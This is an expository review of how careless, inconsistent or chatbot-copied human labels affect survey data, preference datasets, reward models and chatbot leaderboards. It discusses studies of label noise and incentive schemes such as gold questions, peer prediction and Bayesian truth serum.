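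The two kinds of panel differ in other ways. Cornesse and Blom adjusted for age, education, marital status and household size, but people in commercial panels may take many more surveys and have seen hundreds of similar grids. They could learn to straightline through practice, whatever their reason for joining. Members of the random panels were also paid, although about 13% of the people in one of them donated their payments to charity. The study therefore compares people who responded to different invitations, and it can't show what would happen if a panel stopped paying its members.

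### Paying people to answer

Studies of survey rewards come closer to testing the effect of money. In the most worrying of them, Barge and Gehlbach studied two university surveys in 2012 and found that most respondents took shortcuts of some kind. Cole and colleagues report that students in that study who received $15 were much more likely to skip questions, rush and straightline than those who received nothing, but they also note that the study didn't isolate the effect of the reward.

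Cole and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in a much larger survey, with almost 356,000 students at 622 American colleges and universities. About half of the institutions offered a reward, nearly always a lottery. The survey had 14 sets of questions that a student could straightline, and these are the average numbers that students did:

| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| First-year students | 3.42 | 3.25 |
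| Final-year students | 3.55 | 3.37 |

Students who were offered a reward straightlined less, but by under a fifth of one set. The difference was statistically significant because there were so many students, and the researchers describe the effect as near zero. The institutions chose whether to offer a reward, so their students may have differed in other ways. A small chance of winning a prize is also a weak form of payment compared with a wage.

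In the study of utility customers, the researchers first invited people to take a survey about home energy reports without pay, then offered others a guaranteed $5 gift card because too few people had replied. The paid group straightlined 15.1% of their grids on average, and the unpaid group 17.9%. The difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 9.2 percentage points less straightlining with payment to 3.6 points more.

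Unpaid respondents seemed somewhat more interested in the subject, and a larger share of them said they read all of their energy reports. The $5 therefore probably attracted less interested people, as Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues would expect, but these people didn't straightline noticeably more. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect, though, and the researchers hadn't assigned the payment at random.

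A payment in advance may work differently, because the person has already received it and gains nothing more by finishing. *Beyond Response Rates*, a doctoral dissertation, examined how sending people $5 in cash before a national telephone survey affected twelve measures of effort. People who received the money left fewer questions unanswered and had shorter interviews, but most of the other measures hardly changed. Those with shorter interviews may have rushed, or they may have been more cooperative.

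The timing of payment can matter as much as the amount. Wolff, an experimental economist, studied the questionnaires that people fill in at the end of laboratory experiments and found that higher overall pay improved their answers. But participants gave worse answers when they could collect their money as soon as they finished than when everyone had to wait.

This may explain why money seems harmless in most surveys. Someone who gets $5 for a ten-minute survey can save a few minutes by rushing but can't earn any more. A crowdworker on a piece rate is more like Wolff's participants, because finishing early brings the next payment sooner. The survey studies therefore give some reason to think that a reward alone doesn't make people straightline, but they are much less informative about what happens when straightlining lets people earn more in the same time.

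### Letting a language model answer

A labeler can now skip all four steps by pasting the task into a chatbot and copying its verdict. For someone who wants only the money, this is safer than straightlining. The chatbot's ratings vary enough to avoid suspiciously long runs of the same rating, and it can write a convincing explanation if the client asks for one. The labeler can also wait a minute before submitting, so timing won't necessarily reveal the copying.

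By 2026, survey researchers were also checking for AI agents, programs that can complete a questionnaire with little or no help from a person. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) cite a study from that year of how common these agents are among several suppliers of online participants. They add that crowdwork platforms often recruit people in much the same way as opt-in surveys, so they may have the same problem. Some of this could be organized fraud, in which one person runs many accounts, and counting that as a tired labeler losing interest would be misleading.

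A labeler who uses a language model may still be well motivated. A conscientious labeler might ask one to explain a clause in a tax law, then check the explanation against the law. A less motivated labeler might paste in both answers and submit the model's choice. Their labels could look identical, so a client would need to know how a labeler used the model as well as whether they used one.

The labels may also be reasonably accurate. The 2026 course cites evidence that models can match people on narrow, well-defined tasks but can fail on subjective or ambiguous ones. A verdict copied from a model may be better than a careless human guess about whether a summary contains a wrong date. But if the client wants to know which joke people find funnier, the model can only predict their answer, and the client could have got that prediction directly from the model for much less money.

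Copying a language model's choices doesn't remove response biases either. Language models have some of the same biases as people, including a tendency to agree and a preference for the first option. If a labeler always pastes the left-hand answer first, the labels could therefore favor the left side even if the labeler has no side preference.

Comparing labelers won't reliably expose the copying, because people who use the same model will agree with each other. Suppose three labelers judge each comparison and the client takes the majority view. If each labeler is wrong 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong

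3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10%

of the time. If all three copy the same verdict from a model that is also wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong in the full 20% of cases, and the client sees perfect agreement.

Some clients show labelers a language model's answer and ask them to confirm or correct it, which is a form of pre-labeling. In an example from the 2026 course, a table lists a company's emissions as 533, an AI system reports them as 523, and the labeler has to say whether the AI is correct. Clicking "yes" finishes the item, but a labeler who clicks "no" must also type in the right number. Labelers may therefore accept the mistake because they are inclined to agree or because they want to avoid the extra work.

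Even a motivated labeler may accept a label suggested by a model, out of trust in the software. Eckman and colleagues describe a similar problem in surveys that remind people of their previous answer. People tend to say that the old answer still applies, even when their circumstances have changed. Pre-labeling is usually faster than labeling from scratch, but a high rate of agreement with the suggestions may mean that the model is accurate, that labelers trust it too much or that they have stopped checking.

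## What do careless answers do to feedback data and to the models trained on it?

Random clicking mostly makes feedback data less informative, while careless answers that share a pattern can teach a model a preference nobody holds. In experiments, training has still worked with many random errors in the data, although the usual accuracy tests barely detect such errors. How many errors in real feedback data come from weak motivation is harder to estimate, because attentive people also give conflicting answers.

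### How clicking without reading changes a preference

Suppose that a share e of the labels comes from people who ignore the content. Among careful labelers, a share p prefers answer A to answer B. Careless labelers pick A with probability q, which depends on their habits and on where A appears on the screen. The share of recorded labels that favor A is then

(1 − e)p + eq

Say that 80% of careful labelers prefer A and that a fifth of the labels are careless. If the software places the answers at random, someone who always clicks on the left picks A half of the time, so q is 0.5 and the recorded share is

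0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

A still wins, but by a smaller margin. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly sets the gap between the two scores to the log-odds of the recorded share, ln(share / (1 − share)), so the gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05.

Clear preferences lose more than close ones:

| Careful labelers who prefer A | Recorded share with 20% random clicks | Score gap without the random clicks | Score gap with them |
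|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 80% | 74% | 1.39 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

When a fifth of the labels are random, no answer can win more than 90% of its comparisons, so the score gap can't exceed ln 9, or about 2.2. If B contains dangerous advice that nearly every careful labeler would reject, the reward model will still score it below A, but by less than half as much as it should. A confident tone or a neat layout could then more easily make up the difference.

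A developer can partly compensate by collecting more labels. If a fifth of the labels in a close comparison are random clicks, the result moves a fifth of the way toward 50%, and the developer needs about 1.6 times as many labels (1 / 0.8²) to tell which answer people prefer.

More labels don't help when the careless ones all lean the same way. Suppose two answers are equally good, so p is 0.5, and the software always shows A on the side that careless labelers favor. Then q is 1, and the recorded share is

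0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6

In the data, labelers now appear to prefer A by 60% to 40%. Researchers would create the same false lead by favoring their own model in a fifth of comparisons. Testing the reward model on labels the developer set aside won't expose the mistake, because the same habit affects those labels too.

Random placement fixes this problem only if careless labelers choose by position. If they click on whichever answer looks longer, q is close to 1 for long answers wherever they appear.

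### How straightlining links unrelated qualities

Labelers who rate each answer on several qualities can introduce a different error. Suppose 80% rate accuracy and tone carefully, and the two qualities are unrelated. The other 20% straightline, giving the same number for both. Suppose also that both groups' ratings have the same average and the same variance, σ², for each quality.

Among careful labelers, the covariance between the two ratings is 0. Among straightliners it is σ², because their two ratings are always the same number. The covariance across everyone is

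0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × σ² = 0.2σ²

and dividing by the variance gives a correlation of 0.2. Someone analyzing the ratings would conclude that friendlier answers tend to be slightly more accurate.

The result depends on the assumed averages and variances. If careful ratings average 4 and every straightliner gives 4 for everything, the correlation stays at 0. If every straightliner gives 6 instead, and careful ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (6 − 4)² = 0.64, the variance is 0.8 × 1.5² + 0.64 = 2.44, and the correlation is 0.26.

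Whether a reward model learns the false link depends on how straightliners choose the number they repeat. If they choose it without reading the answer, nothing in the text predicts it, and the ratings are just noisier. But a labeler might notice that an answer is friendly, rate its tone 6 and then repeat the 6 for accuracy. A model trained to predict accuracy ratings would then learn to reward friendliness.

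### How much random error training can survive

Researchers usually simulate bad labels by reversing some labels at random. Reversing a label is worse than clicking at random, because someone who clicks at random still agrees with a careful judge half the time. Reversing a share s of the labels therefore changes the recorded preference exactly as much as replacing a share 2s with coin tosses.

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained small language models to summarize Reddit posts and to act as an assistant. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference labels without a separate reward model. A larger model supplied the "correct" preferences, and the researchers reversed some of them. They measured how often the larger model preferred the trained model's answers to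 those the same model gave before DPO.

When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made it worse at 50%.

If all the errors came from random clicking, a 30% error rate would mean that 60% of the labels were coin tosses, and a 45% error rate would mean that 90% were. A developer would notice that much random clicking. Judging by these results, a minority of random clickers wastes money but doesn't ruin the model.

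More recent experiments have found damage at lower error rates. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on Anthropic's public dataset of about 160,000 comparisons and reversed between 10% and 50% of the labels. Reversing about 16% of them halved the smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers, while the larger model's gap halved at about 33%. Random clicking is wrong about half the time, so it would have the same effect if it produced about a third of the labels for the smaller model and two-thirds for the larger one.

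Accuracy hardly changed at first. With 10% of the labels reversed, the smaller model picked the preferred answer only 0.9 percentage points less often. This makes sense because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and a preference that shrinks from 80% to 74% still favors the same answer.

Wu tested whether smaller gaps lead to worse answers by having a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and selecting the one each reward model scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. By that measure, the answers got worse as the share of reversed labels rose, and at 50% they were no better than answers picked at random. But even the reward model trained with half its labels reversed gave its selected answers higher scores when there were more to select from, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have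 thought the answers were improving.

Random errors can also make a reward model more biased, even though they don't systematically favor any kind of answer. In the smaller model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels reversed. Length is an easy pattern to learn, so the model may rely on it more when the labels are less reliable indicators of quality.

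It may also matter which labels are wrong. When Wu reversed the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons, the score gap almost disappeared, while reversing the clearest 30% did much less harm. This is worrying because, in Krosnick's theory of satisficing, people take more shortcuts on difficult questions, so careless labels should be most common on close comparisons.

However, the experiment probably exaggerates the danger, since its labels were wrong on every close comparison, and careless labelers would get about half of those right by luck. Gao and colleagues also tested errors that were more likely on close comparisons. These did about as much harm as the same number of errors spread evenly.

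*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) simulates careless labelers more closely because it replaces labels with random ones instead of reversing them. A reward model trained with half of its labels random still scored about 76% on one standard test and 63% on another, where guessing would score 50%. With all of its labels random, it scored 53% and 45%. Its accuracy held up well on safety questions but fell more on difficult conversations and reasoning. This may be because the right choice is more obvious when one answer is dangerous.

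The training method also matters. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), DPO and a similar method, SimPO, got worse quickly as the share of reversed preferences rose, while methods designed to account for errors were more resilient.

Estimated error rates in real preference data are high. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowdworkers' preferences were wrong in one dataset, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives a figure of 39% for Anthropic's dataset. Random clicking can't plausibly explain all of these errors. A random choice between two answers is wrong about half the time, so if random clicking were the only source of error, 78% of the labels in Anthropic's dataset would have to be random. Some of the "errors" are probably reasonable disagreements, or comparisons where neither answer was clearly better.

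### Voters with nothing at stake

Careless votes can also affect how developers compare finished models. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site ranks the models by fitting the same kind of formula that a reward model uses. Visitors get free access to the models but have little reason to vote carefully.

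In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) tested what would happen if some of these visitors didn't care how they voted. They took 55,000 real votes on 64 models and replaced some with random ones. With 10% of the votes random, one of the three models they examined rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed in 21st.

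These changes sound more dramatic than they are. Random votes only pull results toward a tie, so a model that wins 52% of careful votes would still win

0.9 × 52% + 0.1 × 50% = 51.8%

of all votes. Small changes like this can move a model several places when many models are about equally good. The three models together also appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, so their positions were sensitive to chance. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows how fragile such rankings are. Removing just 0.003% of the votes could change which models came top, although this requires choosing the votes that matter most, and careless votes wouldn't be so well aimed.

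When Zhao and colleagues instead assumed that 10% of the votes always went to the model they were studying, each of the three models rose by at least four places. As with preference labels, careless or dishonest votes do more damage when they all favor the same side.

Nobody knows how many real voters are careless. Zhao and colleagues could not estimate the share, and argued that a careless vote is hard to tell apart from an unusual opinion. To show this, they recruited four computer science students who were passionate about language technology, gave them unlimited time and let them ask questions about the task. The students rated the reasoning, style and other qualities of answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system.

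The students' agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, where 0 is chance. They were about as well motivated as a developer could hope for, yet most of the time they agreed about as little as people who were guessing. A developer who removed labelers for disagreeing with others would have removed some of these students too.

### Reports from commercial projects

Outsiders can rarely inspect the feedback that companies buy, so evidence of low effort in commercial projects comes mainly from leaked documents and former workers. In 2025, *Inc.* magazine reported on a project that the data-labeling company Scale AI had run for Google. Landymore summarizes the findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

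The project was supposed to employ experts, but internal documents from March 2023 to April 2024 described contractors "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information" and submitting reasoning written by a chatbot. Former workers said that many of these people still got paid, that nobody checked whether they had the required degrees, and that some returned after Scale had removed them. One worker who reviewed submissions recalled getting 800 spammers at once. Supervisors were told to run submissions through a program that tries to detect ChatGPT text.

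Scale said that the story contained many inaccuracies and that the company had safeguards to remove spam before work reached customers. If those safeguards worked, the documents show the bad work Scale had to filter out rather than the data Google trained on. The story doesn't give the share of submissions that were spam or show that any Google model got worse.

TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets that Scale had left open to the public, in which it labeled individual contractors "high quality," "low quality" or "cheating." These labels suggest that the company was trying to monitor its workers, but they don't show how accurate its judgments were.

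Low motivation explains only some of the bad answers. Some of the spam may have been organized fraud, and a person without a physics degree working on a physics project may try hard and still write something wrong.

### When the same person gives different ratings

Researchers can check whether labelers agree with themselves, even without access to their motives. Ghafouri and colleagues did this with two public datasets. In PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to chatbots and rated the answers. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) describes the other dataset, in which 100 Americans on Prolific, paid $15 an hour, rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to help with each of 150 requests.

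Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find prompts with similar meanings that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings were at least 15 points apart on a roughly 100-point scale. By this measure, the median labeler was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

The PRISM figure probably overstates the problem. *PRISM-X* (2026) explains that participants rated answers from up to four models to their opening message. Someone can consistently rate a good answer 90 and a bad one 40 for the same prompt. The paper reports an overall inconsistency rate of 19.9% among 683 similar pairs, but 54.9% among almost 44,000 pairs in an appendix. The median of 56.4% seems to come from the larger set, which probably includes many ratings of different answers.

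Even in the smaller set, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers, and only 44 of those 65 came from the same model. PRISM's rating scale was a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that didn't show the score, according to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). To repeat an earlier rating, a person would have had to find the same spot by eye.

The PluriHarms figure has a similar problem. It is based on only seven pairs of requests, and in four of them the researchers themselves thought one request was more harmful than the other. In one of these pairs, for example, one request asked how a school recorded students' grades, and the other asked what personal details the school kept. In about 106 cases, labelers rated the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, as the researchers expected. The 15-point rule counts these sensible ratings as inconsistent, and they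 make up over 40% of the 240 inconsistent cases.

The three pairs of requests that meant the same thing are better evidence. In 16.7% of these cases, a labeler's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave the maximum harm rating of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to much the same request in different words. The wording may have mattered to some labelers, though, because the first request's average rating was 80 and the second's was 65.

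### Answers without opinions

In 44 PRISM cases, someone rated the same answer from the same model differently, and the two ratings were 35 points apart on average. These cases are the hardest to dismiss. One person saw a chatbot reply to "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help three times, and rated it 10, 50 and 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no real opinion. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to a political question had little to do with the answers they had given to the same question months earlier. People without an opinion may still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

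The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. They classified another 14 as constructed preferences, where a person has something to weigh but makes up their mind on the spot. One labeler gave first 87 and later 54 to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West was a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. In four cases the labeler appeared to have misread the answer or misunderstood the task. One person gave 47 and later 1 to a chatbot that had just repeated the user's message. The last case seemed to be a genuine opinion that hadn't settled yet.

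Only the misread answers clearly look like carelessness. After a greeting, there is almost nothing to judge, so bored and conscientious labelers alike might leave the slider anywhere. The researchers inferred the causes from the ratings and the content, and acknowledge that they couldn't observe what people were thinking. They looked only at inconsistent ratings, so the 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are.

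### Whose ratings decide what is harmful

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistent labelers change the result when a developer combines people's ratings. For this they used a different measure, which compares how much a labeler's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with how much that person's ratings vary in general:

inconsistency ratio = variance within the theme / expected variance for randomly chosen prompts

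A ratio well below 1 means that the labeler gives similar ratings to requests on the same theme. The researchers split the labelers at the median and repeatedly drew groups of five. They counted a request as harmful if most of the group rated it above 50. They report that removing the more inconsistent half of the labelers changed the verdict for 18.6% of requests.

That number is hard to reconcile with the appendix, which lists 17 changed verdicts when only the more consistent labelers vote and 11 when only the less consistent ones do. Seventeen of 150 requests is 11.3%, and the total of 28 is 18.7%, so the reported figure may combine the two counts. Li and colleagues also chose mostly borderline requests, aiming for 64% to fall in the middle three of eleven levels of harm, so verdicts on ordinary requests would presumably change less often.

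Still, the two groups had different standards. The more consistent labelers rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average, so removing the less consistent ones would make a model stricter. Random errors alone would have made the less consistent labelers' ratings more scattered, but not necessarily more lenient.

Removing labelers with high inconsistency ratios might not improve the labels. A theme such as self-harm can include both a request for help staying safe and a request for dangerous instructions. Someone who reads both closely will rate them very differently and get a high ratio, while someone who reacts only to the subject will get a low one. The researchers say it is still an open question whether filtering labelers this way would improve a reward model.

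### How much of this is motivation?

Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains their results, because people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. Li and colleagues had hidden three instructions among the requests, such as to give a rating between 40 and 60, and excluded the eight people who failed at least one. The remaining 100 rated obviously harmful requests 92 on average and obviously harmless ones 7, so they were evidently reading much of the time.

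But people can pass these checks without reading everything. Someone who skips a fifth of the items at random has a 51% chance (0.8³) of reading all three instructions. The checks ruled out people who ignored the task altogether, but would have missed many who paid attention only some of the time.

PluriHarms also found that personal traits, including age, education, income, politics, religion and several psychological measures, explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency between labelers. This suggests that developers can't avoid inconsistent labelers by selecting for these traits. But the traits didn't include people's reasons for doing the work, and everyone earned the same hourly rate, so the result provides little evidence about whether better-motivated labelers would be more consistent.

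Wu also tested how firmly 50 Prolific workers held their preferences. Each worker compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After four of the choices, the software showed the worker the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it and asked them why. The workers didn't say anything was wrong in 91% of these 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four switches.

One worker chose an answer about why people associate Lucifer with the morning star. When the software then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the worker praised it as "specific and accurate." A written explanation therefore doesn't prove that a labeler compared the answers carefully.

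Low effort may explain some of these missed switches, but people also miss switches in other settings. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, participants failed to notice 87% of them. Some of Wu's workers also gave reasons that fitted their real choice, which suggests that they remembered it but didn't realize the software had switched the answers. Others may have noticed the switch and not bothered to object.

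### Five versions of one task

Task design can change the labels even when labelers' motives are the same. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, asked 917 Prolific workers in the United States whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. They randomly assigned each worker to one of five versions of the task. Three workers labeled each of the 3,000 tweets in every version, and all workers received a fixed hourly wage.

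| Version | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A: both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B: hate speech, then offensive language, for each tweet | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| C: offensive language, then hate speech, for each tweet | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D: hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E: offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

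Workers reported a quarter more hate speech in version D than in version A, although the tweets were the same. In versions D and E, workers found less of whichever category they looked for in the second half. Kern and colleagues suggest that the workers may have been tired by then. In version A, workers could tick both boxes, but some may have satisficed by ticking one and moving on.

The researchers then trained language models on the labels from each version and tested them on labels from all five. Models trained on version A were the worst at recognizing offensive language, with a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) of 77.2%. The best, trained on version C, reached 80.2%. The version A models' predictions about offensive language also differed more from the other models' predictions than those differed from one another. For hate speech,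 accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

The differences are modest. The test labels came from the same five versions, so a higher score shows closer agreement with the workers overall rather than with an independent truth. But the study assigned workers to versions at random, so differences in their motives are unlikely to explain the differences in scores. Kern and colleagues suspect that version A is the most common design in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

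## What can payment and task design do about it?

Developers can pay labelers for answering test questions correctly, score labelers against one another, or change the task so that shortcuts are less tempting. The payment schemes have a mathematical basis, but researchers have tested them mostly on existing data and simulated labelers. Some task changes have helped in experiments with real people, though only modestly.

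### Paying for answers the client already knows

A gold question is an item with a known answer that a client mixes into the ordinary work. Suppose a batch contains 40 comparisons, ten of them gold, and the client pays a bonus for getting at least eight of the ten right. A careful labeler who gets 90% of such questions right will earn the bonus about 93% of the time, while someone who guesses between the two options will earn it about 5% of the time.

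If a careful comparison takes three minutes and a guess takes one, guessing on the whole batch saves 80 minutes, which is worth $20 at $15 an hour. Being careful raises the chance of a bonus by 87.5 percentage points, so it pays if the bonus is more than

$20 / 0.875 ≈ $23

or about 57 cents a comparison. Ten gold questions are enough to encourage care on all 40 comparisons, as long as the labeler can't tell which ten they are.

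Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, analyzed such bonuses with a principal-agent model, which economists use when one party hires another but can't see how hard they work. The company first announces a base payment, a bonus and a pass mark. The labeler then chooses a level of care, θ. In one version of the model, θ is the share of comparisons that the labeler judges properly, and they flip a coin for the rest. The labeler chooses θ to maximize

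average value of the pay − E(θ)

where E(θ) is the burden of being that careful, and turns the job down if they have a better alternative. The company wants to maximize the value of the labels minus what it pays. It can't observe θ, so it has to estimate it from the answers to n gold questions.

The main theorem shows that, with a well-chosen bonus, the company's loss from not being able to see the labeler's effort shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. This is slow because labelers can adjust their effort to the test. If their care were fixed, the risk of failing someone who deserved to pass would shrink exponentially.

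For example, suppose there are 100 gold questions and the pass mark is 80. The labeler who is 90% accurate passes about 99.9% of the time. If they start guessing on a tenth of the comparisons, their accuracy falls to 86%, but they still pass about 96% of the time. With ten gold questions, the same guessing would have cut their chance of passing from 93% to 85%. The longer test makes it safer to slack off a little, so labelers can let their accuracy slip to just above the pass mark. The company can raise the pass mark closer to the standard it wants, but then some careful people will fail.

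*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a related paper by Liu, Wang and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, shows that paying a set amount for each correct answer is better in theory. The company's loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so going from 25 gold questions to 100 would cut it by 75%, compared with about 58% for a single bonus. Every mistake costs the labeler the same amount, so there is no pass mark above which they can ease off. However, these rates apply as n gets large and don't show which scheme is better with only ten gold questions.

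Liu, Wang and colleagues assume that labelers always find careful work a burden. Their model excludes labelers who would read both answers even without a bonus, so it can't show whether a bonus would crowd out those labelers' interest. Ho and colleagues' model, by contrast, allowed for people who take pride in their work.

### A small test with real labelers

Liu, Cai and colleagues conclude that good gold questions have clear answers and look like the rest of the work. To find such questions, they picked the comparisons where a reward model was most confident about which answer people would prefer. In most of the six preference datasets they checked, the model's predictions matched the recorded labels more than 90% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident.

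They then paid 90 people on Prolific £1 each to choose the safer answer in nine comparisons. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned another 50 pence. Half of the participants saw ordinary-looking gold questions. The other half saw the same two questions with a note giving the answer to select for the bonus, as in a typical attention check.

The researchers compared people's accuracy on the other seven questions:

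| Type of gold question | Got both gold questions right | Missed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking questions separated good labelers from worse ones more clearly, with a gap of 11 points instead of 7. But one question out of seven is worth 14 points, and each group had only 45 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Everyone was also offered the bonus, so the experiment tested whether a client can use gold questions to find careless labelers, but it can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

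### When there is no right answer

A client who uses gold questions on matters of taste may punish people for sincere opinions. Suppose a careful labeler disagrees with the client's answer to three of the ten gold questions. If they have a 10% chance of matching the client on each of those three and a 90% chance on each of the other seven, they will earn the bonus only about 14% of the time. They could earn it much more often by guessing what the client thinks.

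The client can avoid this by using only comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees, but these tend to be easy. One gold question in the Prolific experiment compared two answers to a request for a way to harvest endangered species without attracting legal attention. One answer began by suggesting licensed contractors, and the other by saying there was no efficient, legal way to do it. A labeler could probably pick the safer answer from the first sentences alone. Someone who skims could therefore pass the gold questions while doing poor work on difficult comparisons, where Krosnick's theory predicts that labelers take the most shortcuts.

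Gold questions also stop working if labelers can recognize them. A labeler who spots all ten can judge those carefully, guess on the other 30, and still earn the bonus 93% of the time. Labelers can work together to identify gold questions by comparing which questions keep coming up. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite a 2018 study of this kind of attack by Checco and others, and recommend using between a few dozen and a hundred gold questions.

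A client could instead have an expert check a sample of ordinary labels, but this reveals little when opinions are divided. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A, and both the labeler and the expert choose A with that probability. If the labeler is careful, the two will agree

0.6² + 0.4² = 52%

of the time, compared with 50% if the labeler flips a coin. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many labels an ideal expert would need to check to tell a fully careful labeler from one who is somewhat less careful. For three of the four datasets they examined, it took between 100 and 500 labels to bring the risk of error down to a reasonable level. A client who could afford to do this for every labeler might as well pay the experts to do the labeling.

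They propose showing labelers some comparisons twice and checking whether they choose the same answer. No expert is necessary, and people with unusual opinions can still pass. If a labeler judges a share η of the comparisons carefully, and δ is the chance that a careful labeler is effectively guessing, the two choices match with probability

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

When δ is 2%, a labeler who is always careful matches 99% of the time, and one who is careful on 80% of comparisons matches about 89% of the time. In the researchers' calculations, this method usually worked better than expert checks, especially when opinions were closely divided.

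However, real people may be much less consistent than that. A careful labeler who is only 70% sure of each choice may match their own earlier choice just 58% of the time. Some careless people are perfectly consistent. Someone who always picks the left-hand answer will match every time unless the client swaps the answers on the second showing, and someone who always picks the longer answer will match even then. The model doesn't account for either of these careless labelers because it assumes that careless people choose at random.

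### Scoring labelers against each other

Economists have looked for ways to reward honest answers when nobody knows the right one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses using two of them, peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum, to collect feedback for RLHF.

Suppose Ana and Ben each judge whether a joke is offensive. People find 20% of similar jokes offensive. If one person finds a joke offensive, there is a 40% chance that another person will too. If the first person doesn't, the chance that another person will is 15%. Ana finds this joke offensive. If she gets paid only for giving the same answer as Ben, she should say it isn't offensive, because Ben probably thinks it isn't.

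Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, pays her for how well her answer predicts Ben's:

1. Ana and Ben answer separately.
2. The software turns Ana's answer into a prediction about Ben. "Offensive" becomes a 40% chance that he finds the joke offensive, and "not offensive" becomes a 15% chance.
3. The software compares the prediction with Ben's answer, counting "offensive" as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, and pays Ana $1 × (1 − error²).

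If Ben answers honestly, Ana can expect 76 cents for telling the truth:

0.4 × (1 − 0.6²) + 0.6 × (1 − 0.4²) = 0.76

If she lies, she can expect about 70 cents. Honesty pays even though Ben will probably disagree with her.

But this works only if other labelers are honest too. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that labelers may earn at least as much if everyone gives uninformative answers. If everyone clicks "not offensive" without reading, each earns about 98 cents a joke, compared with an average of 85 cents if everyone is honest. In this example, if enough labelers do this, the scheme rewards others for doing the same.

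It also gives Ana little reason to read the joke. If everyone else is honest and she always clicks "not offensive", she can expect about 84 cents, only a cent less than if she read the joke and answered truthfully. The client could make reading worthwhile by multiplying the payments and subtracting a fixed amount, but Ana's income would then depend heavily on luck.

In Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each labeler answers two questions: whether the joke is offensive, and what percentage of other people will say it is. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. If 30% of labelers choose "offensive" but the typical prediction was 20%, that answer earns ln(0.30 / 0.20) ≈ 0.41 points, while "not offensive" earns ln(0.70 / 0.80) ≈ −0.13. A minority opinion can therefore earn more than the majority one. Labelers also earn points for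 accurate predictions. The method relies on the fact that people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. It also requires labelers to answer an extra question about every item.

*Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) adapts peer prediction to comparisons. If people generally prefer answer A to answer B, then a third answer, C, should beat B more often than it beats A. In simplified form, a labeler who chooses A over B gets a bonus if a second labeler prefers C to B, and a penalty if a third labeler prefers C to A. If everyone clicks the same way without reading, the bonus and the penalty cancel out. Chen and colleagues proved that, under the paper's assumptions, labelers who all follow the same strategy earn the most when that strategy is to tell the truth.

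Labelers could still share a shortcut that depends on the answers. If everyone picks the longer answer, their choices will also be in a consistent order, and the scheme will reward them. A client can use peer scoring to tell that labelers are responding to the same thing, but not whether that thing is quality.

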